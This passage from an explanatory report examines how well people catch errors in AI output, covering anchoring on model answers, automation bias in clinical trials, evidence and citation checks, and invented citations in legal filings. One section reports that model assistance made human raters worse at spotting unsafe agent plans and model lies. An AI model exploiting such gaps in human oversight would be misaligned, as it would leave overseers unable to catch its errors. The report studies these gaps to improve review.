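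In 38 reviews without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they had the source and a clear instruction. They took 11.4 minutes per review, far longer than a busy clinic would allow and more than four times the median time that Groningen's clinicians spent on a whole reply.

Some of those misses are debatable. Someone has to identify natural errors afterwards, and here another model did so, guided by a human-written summary. Bedi and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of two clinicians. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the clinicians' lists of omissions matched each other at 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations, and the model's list matched theirs at 0.80 and 0.66. Another clinician would therefore also have left out some of the content that the reviewers "missed".

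Almost any reviewer can seem to miss many errors if the text is held to a strict enough standard. *One note in three* used a verification panel, which accepted only about a tenth of the candidate errors and only 6% of the candidate omissions. Fox and colleagues later showed ten of the rejected omissions to a physician co-author, who judged none of them to be real and abstained on two. If the census had counted every candidate as an error, a clinician who sensibly ignored most of them would have had a very low detection rate.

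Bedi and colleagues also tested software that highlights source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. In 37 reviews with the software, either it or the clinicians pointed out 79% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer than those without it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60% of the omissions, up from 50% without the software, but this increase could be due to chance.

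It is less clear that the software improved the summaries. Omissions, as counted by an automated labeller, fell by similar amounts whether or not reviewers used it. A reviewer can see a flag and decide that the content does not belong in the summary, or simply not act on it. Counting what reviewers notice can therefore show a large improvement even when the text that reaches the reader barely changes.

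### Where review removes most of the errors

Review has worked much better on dictated notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these figures are shares of notes with at least one such error, review removed all such errors from about seven of every eight notes that had them.

One reason may be that the reviewer of a dictated note has an exact reference, since the text should match what the speaker said. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test in which a dentist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. A person comparing the text with the recording can see that the two differ without working out the right treatment. Errors were also frequent, so reviewers had good reason to expect more. The task was also well defined, because reviewers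 did not have to decide which parts of the conversation belonged in the record.

The other studies suggest that none of these conditions is enough by itself. In the coding experiment, errors were frequent and participants had a written list of requirements to check against, yet they missed most of the silent defects. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians had the complete source but found only half of the omissions. Detection seems to depend on how directly the reviewer can compare the output with the reference. Each phrase of a dictated note corresponds to a moment in the recording. To check a program against a requirement, the reviewer has to invent an input that would reveal a violation, because the requirement does not correspond to one line of code. To check a summary, the reviewer has to go through the source, judge which facts matter and then look for each of them.

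These studies used different people, errors and measures, so they cannot show how much each condition affects detection. They do give organisations a reason not to assume that a detection rate from one kind of review applies to another. Staff who reliably correct transcripts may catch far fewer errors when the same software summarises the conversation, even though the screen and the approve button look the same.

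### How often people check in ordinary use

All of these detection rates come from people whom researchers asked to review something. In everyday use, people decide whether to check, and that decision determines coverage. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked an open question about whether they check what generative AI gives them. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. Only 13% said they always check.

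These answers are self-reported, and being asked about checking may lead some people to overstate how much they do. The kinds of checking also vary widely. About a quarter of respondents said they compare the output with other sources, such as websites or a search engine. Others read it for relevance, grammar or tone, which would do little to expose a false statement in fluent text.

People who skip checks often gave sensible reasons. Some use AI only for entertainment or for tasks where a mistake would not matter, and others said that checking would cancel out the time they had saved. Several had checked at first and stopped once the results seemed reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar reasons when they interviewed 12 regular users before their experiment. One had stopped checking after deciding that the system was doing a good job, and another resumed checking only after an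 AI cited an article that did not exist.

In the survey, 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip the check when the only errors are ones they cannot easily spot. The formula for residual errors given earlier does not cover this habit, because it applies only when reviewers choose outputs at random. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 20 of the wrong ones look odd while 30 look plausible. A user who investigates every odd-looking answer but no others, and does so without error, will catch the 20 and miss the 30, however long they spend on each investigation.

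## How a model's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who misses an error in a draft might have made the same mistake without the draft, or might have known the right answer until the draft suggested another one. The planted-error studies of physicians and programmers can't tell these cases apart, because all the participants saw the machine's output. Other researchers have compared how people answer when they see the machine's answers and when they don't, looking separately at the questions the machine got wrong.

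### How an answer becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how it can work. In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. An image classifier labelled each photograph, and for some participants a language model, GPT-4V, explained the label. One photograph showed a harmless mole that looked irregular. The classifier labelled it melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label with the textbook signs of the disease, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

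Someone who reads the model's diagnosis before deciding starts from melanoma and checks whether the photograph fits. They look at the features mentioned in the explanation, and the mole does look irregular, so the diagnosis seems to fit. Ambiguous colours and edges then look like further evidence. The person now has little reason to ask whether a harmless mole could look the same, the question that would have exposed the error. Their trust in a system that is usually right also makes any remaining doubt easier to dismiss.

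The experiment recorded answers and confidence, so this account of what happens in between is an interpretation, but the results fit it. When the classifier was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points if they saw the verdict with only a confidence score, and by 21.1 points if they saw the language model's explanation. With heat maps and similar photographs, which take more effort to interpret, the fall was between those two figures.

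Anyone who approves finished text is in the same position as these participants, because they see an answer, such as a drafted reply or summary, before they have thought about the question.

### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Let p be the share of items that the model gets wrong, a the reviewer's accuracy on those items, and b the reviewer's accuracy on the items that the model gets right. Then

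overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Seeing the model's answer tends to lower a, the reviewer's accuracy when the model is wrong, and raise b, their accuracy when the model is right. If the model is usually right, b has more weight in overall accuracy, so overall accuracy can improve while the reviewer gets worse at catching errors. On a yes-or-no question, a equals the detection rate, because a reviewer who sees that the answer is wrong also knows the right one.

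Xu and colleagues gave each lay participant 12 photographs, of which the classifier got ten right and two wrong. The language model's explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points on the ten and lowered it by 21.1 points on the two, for an average gain of 7.7 points. This was the largest average gain of the four formats tested, compared with 4.8 points for the plain verdict. A manager who looked only at averages would choose the explanations, even though they lowered accuracy the most on the photographs the classifier got wrong. At these rates, the explanations would raise average accuracy until the classifier was wrong about 39% of the time.

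*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, with 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and involved tasks similar to overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

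Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order and with the model's top choice unmarked. In a third arrangement, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in those it could answer with high confidence and left the rest to the rater.

| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
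|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points | fell from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Partly completed subtasks | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points | rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the items. Raters did worse on those items, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, and better on the rest, which raised it by 4.8, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Raters working alone were right on about 500 of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while raters with the candidate answers were right on about 280. The share of unsafe detailed plans that raters failed to recognise as unsafe rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with candidate answers and to 15.1% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans improved.

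Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When the model's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the lie-detection items and 16% on items about people's preferences between two replies. Picking at random would have done better. Since the raters could not see the model's ranking, they must have been drawn to the same wrong answer by its content, its rationale or a mistake they shared with the model.

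The subtask arrangement was meant to reserve the uncertain parts for people, but the model was seldom uncertain. On a set of cultural knowledge questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. The raters ended up reviewing the model's work instead of contributing their own.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate studies and can't show that they assigned them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also scored raters against answers that the models gave separately, which were not always the ones raters saw. For two datasets, the separate answers came from models that could search the web, while the assistants could not. This probably explains part of the loss on one of them, a set of factual questions where raters with candidate answers did 26.3 points worse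 than raters working alone. The raters were crowdworkers without a professional's knowledge or responsibilities, and the researchers had picked datasets that models found hard, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a hospital or an office. But under two different arrangements, accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, which is the pattern anchoring would produce.

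### The corrections that an independent reviewer could make

Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, and the *risk* as the reverse. For unassisted raters and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% of all items and the risk was 15.5%. Sonnet answered 65.3% of items correctly, so a system that always picked the right answer when either the rater or Sonnet had it would reach 78.0%.

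The opportunity is large because people and models tend to make different mistakes. Raters' errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, so a person working independently adds more new information than a second model does. Showing people the model's answer reduces this advantage. With three candidate answers on the screen, the opportunity fell to about 7% of items.

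An organisation can use this opportunity only if it has a rule for choosing between the human's answer and the model's without knowing which is right. Shi and colleagues call this routing. Some of their rules chose the more confident source, some switched to the human when the model's confidence was low, and others used a statistical model to predict which source was right. They tested the rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

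Confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For agreement among the three raters, the figure was 64%. A rule based on such signals finds some of the human corrections but also throws out many correct model answers, and it is least likely to consult a person when the model is confidently wrong. The assistance could make the problem worse, since raters who worked with the pre-filled subtasks reported higher confidence and the rule picked their answers more often.

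### Physicians who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, which avoids the problem of unmatched groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the advice was unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

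Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

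The average again understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If that group also scored about 85% on its three sound cases, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. Wrong advice still affected physicians who had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

The researchers set out to measure automation bias, according to the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads an incorrect textbook entry or hears a wrong suggestion from a colleague will also make worse diagnoses. A lower score shows that wrong advice did harm, but not that physicians gave it extra weight because it came from a machine.

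The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, US clinicians with only conventional references scored 75% on six written cases, which gives a rough baseline. Compared with that, 62% would mean that bad advice did real harm. But the physicians were different and the cases may have been too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

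A cleaner design would give physicians the same flawed text but tell some that it came from a language model and others that it came from a colleague. It would do the same with correct text and add a group that received no advice. If flawed text lowered scores equally under both labels, the cause would be misinformation. Any additional drop under the machine label would be automation bias. The researchers could also record whether physicians opened their other references.

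The hospital's remedy for a wrong diagnosis depends on its cause. Warnings about machines address undue trust in technology. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used accuracy notices and confidence colours as warnings of this kind. If a fluent wrong suggestion from any source would have led to the same diagnosis, physicians need independent evidence, or time to think before they see the suggestion.

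### A failing system that few people noticed

Errors in practice may come in runs, for example after a faulty software update. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice such a failure. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from a classifier. They had read that it was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

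Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound on their own before seeing the machine's advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the experiment. The drop therefore came from the advice and not from harder sounds.

In the last block, the system was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they disagreed with it. They disagreed 58% of the time. But when the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

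Physicians can thus overrule a machine repeatedly without concluding that it is broken. A hospital that counted the disagreements could have reached that conclusion. In the first block, participants were wrong on about 19% of sounds and the machine on 10%, so the two disagreed on at most 29%. By the last block, the disagreement rate had at least doubled. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers can detect malfunctions better than a physician working under time pressure, because they can monitor a system across many patients.

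Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to review of text. The classifier was not a language model and gave only a verdict, with no argument for a reader to check. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the sample, although experience did not affect the results. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The mismatch between sound and picture also makes it impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong verdicts alone.

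### Whether expertise protects reviewers

The best evidence that experts can resist wrong advice comes from a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs, a much harder task than telling a mole from a melanoma. The machine's suggestions raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 21 points, and wrong suggestions had almost no effect, even when a language model had written a plausible explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

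But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The lay participants had started at about 70% and lost 21 points, or roughly three in ten of their correct answers. If the physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have dropped by only 3 or 4 points. Across roughly 380 readings with a wrong suggestion, that is about 13 fewer correct answers, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

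Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning participants who were never right when the machine was wrong. A weak diagnostician can easily meet this definition while ignoring the machine. Someone who is right on 11.5% of cases, for example, would miss both of two given cases 78% of the time. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill, so the difference between physicians and students is weaker evidence for resistance than it seems.

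Specialists working in their own field are a better test. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an image model called PulmoFoundation, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer.

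In 81 of these 93 matches, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so most were not due to its influence. The cases the model got wrong were hard for people too, another instance of a shared blind spot. Of the 34 readings that pathologists had got right alone, they kept the right diagnosis in 22 and switched to the model's wrong one in 12 when they could see it. In another four readings, pathologists who had been wrong alone were right despite the model's error. Overall, the pathologists were right on 28% of the model's errors when working alone and on 22% when they could see its prediction.

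So these experts kept their correct initial answers in about two thirds of the cases where the model's advice was wrong. This proportion is imprecise because it is based on only 34 readings. Experts can also change their answers on a second reading for reasons unrelated to the model.

The pathologists also resisted correct advice. In 797 readings, the model was right and the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had been wrong, and in 324 of these (41%) the final diagnosis was still wrong. In another 20 readings, the pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis that the model shared. In total, pathologists overruled 344 correct predictions and fixed only 26 wrong ones. The model alone would have made 120 errors, but the assisted pathologists made 438. The trial took place at a hospital that had supplied some of the model's training slides, so the model may do worse elsewhere. But on these cases,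 deferring to the model more often would have reduced total errors, even though it would have let more of the model's mistakes through.

The average hides the most when the model is good, as the changes in people's accuracy show:

| Reviewers | Items the machine got wrong | Change on those items | Change on the rest | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers with candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 35% | −16.1 points | +7.3 | −0.8 |
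| Lay people with written explanations (Xu and colleagues) | 17% | −21.1 points | +13.4 | +7.7 |
| Pathologists with a predicted diagnosis (Guo and colleagues) | 2% | −6.7 points | +8.8 | +8.5 |

A hospital that tested PulmoFoundation by overall accuracy would barely detect the lost corrections, because they affect so few readings. To measure them, it would have to report accuracy separately for the cases the model gets wrong. If the model were very accurate, the hospital would also need to test many cases, or plant errors, to have enough cases with wrong answers.

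### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers record their own judgement first, is the obvious remedy for anchoring, but the evidence for it is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that forcing people to think before or while they use an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on it, and recommendations to use the method often rest on that work. More recent trials with medical tasks have been less encouraging.

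Schlicker and colleagues' experiment tested the method by making some participants classify each heart sound before seeing the verdict. They did no better overall than those who saw the verdict first. In the last block, where every verdict was wrong, they did worse, with 52% accuracy against 65%. With 24 people per group, that gap is less than two standard errors, so on its own it does not show that forcing an initial answer does harm. But forcing one clearly gave no large benefit when a reviewer's independence mattered most.

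One possible reason is that people can form a judgement without trusting it. In the forced group, participants' confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the system did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants took the growing number of disagreements with the system as a sign that they themselves were wrong. Participants had read that the system was 96% accurate and had no comparable figure for their own performance.

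In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the order made no difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. But showing the machine's answer first raised the share of deferential participants, by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw a language model's explanation. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the human judgement first. Their measure of deference has the weakness described above, so the accuracy finding deserves more weight.

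Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters, using GPT-4 and 70 clinicians. Some clinicians saw GPT-4's analysis of a case before giving their own. Others wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system and could then revise them. The average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This fits the formula for overall accuracy, since GPT-4 alone scored 87% and following it usually helped. The trial did not report separate results for cases where GPT-4 was wrong, which are the cases cognitive forcing is meant to help with.

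The same trial found that the model anchored on the clinicians' answers when it received them, even though the prompt told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when it had received the clinician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. The clinician then received apparent confirmation from what was supposed to be a second opinion. An organisation that uses cognitive forcing should therefore hide the reviewer's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

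Another option is to hide the model's verdict from the reviewer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people checking facts relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its conclusion. The reviewer still gets some of the model's help without being anchored to its verdict, at least for questions that documents can settle.

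Even if forcing reviewers to answer first does not improve their final answers, it records what they thought before the model could influence them. The organisation can compare this record with the model's output and send disagreements to another person, so that the first reviewer's loss of confidence no longer decides the outcome. In Shi and colleagues' data, either Sonnet or the unassisted raters, but not both, were right on 28% of items. These items include every model error that the raters could have corrected. A colleague would have to check all of them, plus any items where the two gave different wrong answers. Of the 22% of items that both got wrong, those with matching wrong answers would mostly go undetected.

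Forcing adds only seconds to a yes-or-no classification, but for a letter or a case summary it brings back much of the work the draft was meant to save.

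## Evidence requirements: making the output show its sources

An evidence requirement should let a reviewer find errors by comparing each claim with its source, without redoing the work. This works only if the source exists, the reviewer reads it, and reading it exposes the error.

### From claim to verdict

A complete check has five steps.

1. Someone splits the output into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. Software can do the splitting, but a reader has to confirm that it left nothing out, because nobody will check a claim that is missing from the list.
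2. The writer or the system attaches a source to each claim, preferably with the page or passage. Software can flag claims that have no source.
3. Software looks the source up in a database and compares the title, authors, date and page numbers with the record.
4. A reader opens the source and decides whether it supports the claim. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word. A language model can also suggest whether a passage supports a claim, but that suggestion may itself be wrong.
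5. The reader marks the claim verified, rejected or unresolved. "Rejected" means that the claim can't go out with that source, although it may still be true. "Unresolved" means that nobody could complete the check.

The third label is needed because a failed lookup does not prove that a source is invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million and flags the ones it cannot find. A real decision could be missing from the database, so a flagged citation should stay unresolved until somebody has searched elsewhere.

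For example, in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Judge Watkins, 2025), a divorce appeal in the US state of Georgia, the husband's lawyer asked the appeals court to award attorney's fees for the appeal. The lawyer's brief said that a state statute allowed such awards when an action, including an appeal, lacked substantial justification, and that a court had awarded fees in a divorce appeal called *Johnson v. Johnson*, decided in 2009.

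The request contains two claims, one about what the statute allows and one about what happened in *Johnson*. Both claims have a source, so they pass the second step. At the third step, the statute exists, but the judges could not find *Johnson* by its name, citation or supposed ruling, so they could reject that claim.

A reviewer still has to read the statute. It exists, but the same appeals court had held more than 30 years earlier that it does not authorise fees for appeals, and Georgia's Supreme Court had repeatedly confirmed this, so the reviewer rejects the claim about the statute too. If the lawyer had only looked up the citations and replaced *Johnson* with a real case, the request would still have been wrong.

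### Four ways a citation can fail

Of the 15 case citations in the same brief, seven were to cases that did not exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. Even a perfect check of whether each case exists would have missed those four.

Hicks matches common legal mistakes with the checks that can find them. The same approach works for other kinds of text:

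| Failure | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | *Johnson v. Johnson* | A database lookup |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The four irrelevant cases in the same brief | Reading the cited passage |
| Outdated or selective source | A court decision that a higher court later set aside | A record of later changes, or a search for what the text left out |
| True citation beside a false conclusion | A correct statement of the law applied to the wrong facts | Someone who knows the subject and the case |

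Lawyers check for outdated decisions with a citator, a service that records whether later courts have overturned or weakened a ruling. Software can flag these rulings, but a reader has to interpret the flag. For example, the 1991 decision that settled the question of fees in Georgia was later overruled on other grounds, so a program that rejected every overruled case would have rejected a source that was still correct about fees.

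Selective sourcing is harder to find, because each claim can pass all five steps. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, a summary containing only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. For example, a guideline might recommend a drug except during pregnancy, and a draft to a pregnant patient might cite only the recommendation. The cited sentence exists and supports the claim, so the reviewer will find the error only by reading beyond that sentence. An evidence requirement applies to what the text asserts, so it does little to catch omissions.

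A conclusion can also be false when every citation is accurate. In the Georgia case, fees would have been unjustified even if the statute had covered appeals. The statute applies to actions that lack substantial justification, and the court had already established that the wife's appeal was not frivolous when it accepted her application to appeal. A citation check would also miss the errors Hicks describes in tests of AI-written briefs, where even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

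### How often the cited sources support the answer

Many systems now search a collection of documents before answering and cite what they find, a method known as retrieval. This gives the model real sources to cite, but its answer may still go beyond them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%.

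*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often citations supported a medical system's answers and what physicians did with them. The system, CORA, answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease from clinical guidelines and a textbook. It searched for relevant passages, judged whether it had found enough, and searched up to twice more if it had not. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then received the ten best passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to list the ones it had used.

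Three physicians rated each source cited in the answers to 192 questions. They judged 60.6% of the sources supportive, and by majority vote 80.2% of the answers had at least one supporting source. About two in five citations therefore failed the fourth step of the procedure, although every one led to a real document. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

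### What physicians did with the citations

In the main study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, or 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and rated whether each source contained enough information to support that answer. They were instructed to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

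Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse.

The results look different when the decisions are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
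|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice when a citation seemed to support it. They also gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support wrong advice, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong advice.

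The second row rests on only 48 decisions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The researchers also did not control which answers came with convincing citations, so the difference is only an association. Some questions may have both turned up misleading passages and left physicians unsure. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those who already found it persuasive may have been more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations, which would pair right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant or contradictory sources, or with none.

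The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain. Some of the gain could even have come from a second look at the question.

The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34% after they saw its answer, while in the other 644 it rose from 73% to 90%. Studies of advice without sources found the same pattern, so showing the evidence did not stop wrong advice from lowering accuracy.

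In 46 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physician judged that no source supported its answer. A rule that rejected every answer without apparent support would have stopped half of the errors. It would also have rejected 122 of the 644 correct answers (19%), so only about a quarter of its rejections would have been justified. Basing the rule on a majority vote of three physicians would hardly have helped, since it would have rejected the answers to only 13 of the 24 questions that CORA got wrong.

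These physicians were specialists and had help that a busy reviewer might not get. CORA's interface highlighted the relevant sentences and required them to rate every source before continuing. The main difficulty was that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn the reader when a search found only weak evidence and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

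### Whether anyone opens the source

Outside a study, readers decide whether to open a source. If they open a share o of the cited sources and notice a share r of the errors those sources could reveal, they catch o × r of all such errors. The physicians noticed roughly half of these errors. A reader who noticed half but opened only one source in ten would catch 5%.

The CORA study cannot be used to estimate o, because reading the sources was compulsory. Nor can the survey by Kelley and colleagues, which recorded people's own accounts of whether they check, not how many citations they open. An organisation that relies on citations could record how often its reviewers open them and how long each source stays on screen. These records would not prove that reviewers read the sources carefully, but they would show when a source could not have corrected a reviewer's mistake because nobody opened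 it.

Citations may do harm if readers never open them, because readers could become more willing to accept an answer without catching any of its errors. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Court cases provide real-world evidence of what happens when people don't open the cited sources, because legal citations are easy to look up and the other side has a strong reason to check them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer cited seven cases to the trial court, none of which appears to exist. The trial court's order, which the same lawyer seems to have drafted, cited two of them. The invented cases got past both the lawyer and the judge before the wife exposed them on appeal. Even after that, the lawyer's next brief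 contained the 11 bad citations described above.

The appeals court cancelled the order and sent the matter back for a new hearing. It suspected that AI had produced the invented cases but made no finding on how they got into the order. A search for two case names would have revealed the error, but the wife had to win an appeal to undo it.

A firm with detailed rules made a similar mistake in 2026. In a letter to a New York bankruptcy court, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that an emergency motion filed on 9 April included AI hallucinations. The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they use AI tools, and trains them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It said that its lawyers had not followed this policy and that its separate citation review had also missed the errors. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors about a week after the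 filing.

The corrections attached to the letter show what a reviewer would have needed to check. Some changed the volume, page numbers and year cited for a real case. Others changed quotations or descriptions of what a court had decided. A lookup could expose a wrong volume number, but a reviewer would have to read the decision to catch a wrong description of it. Sullivan & Cromwell also said that some of the errors seemed to be at least partly manual, so AI may not have caused all of them.

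These subtler errors may now be more typical. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled on a brief whose quotations and assertions the cited cases did not support. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the court's remark that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. If models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, a larger share of the remaining errors will pass the lookup, and a reader will have to catch them.

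### What the case count can and cannot measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

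This count cannot be used to calculate what share of invented citations lawyers catch, because nobody records how many appear in their drafts or how many they remove before filing. A case enters the database only after a lawyer or a self-represented party has filed the error, someone else has noticed it and a court has written about it. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations.

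If 400 cases enter the database in a quarter, they could come from 800 bad filings, of which courts and opponents noticed half, or from 4,000, of which they noticed a tenth. The count could also be the same whether the people filing had stopped nine out of ten bad drafts beforehand or almost none.

The fall during 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Models may have invented fewer cases, or lawyers may have checked more carefully. But judges may also have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them, and late discoveries may still raise the figures for recent quarters. The improvement Charlotin describes is plausible, but the count alone is not enough to confirm it.

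A law firm could plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. It would need to report results for invented and misdescribed cases separately, since good results on invented cases could hide poor results on misdescribed ones.

### Invented references in conference papers

Academic reviewers have also let invented references through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The conference had told its reviewers to look for such errors, according to a NeurIPS statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

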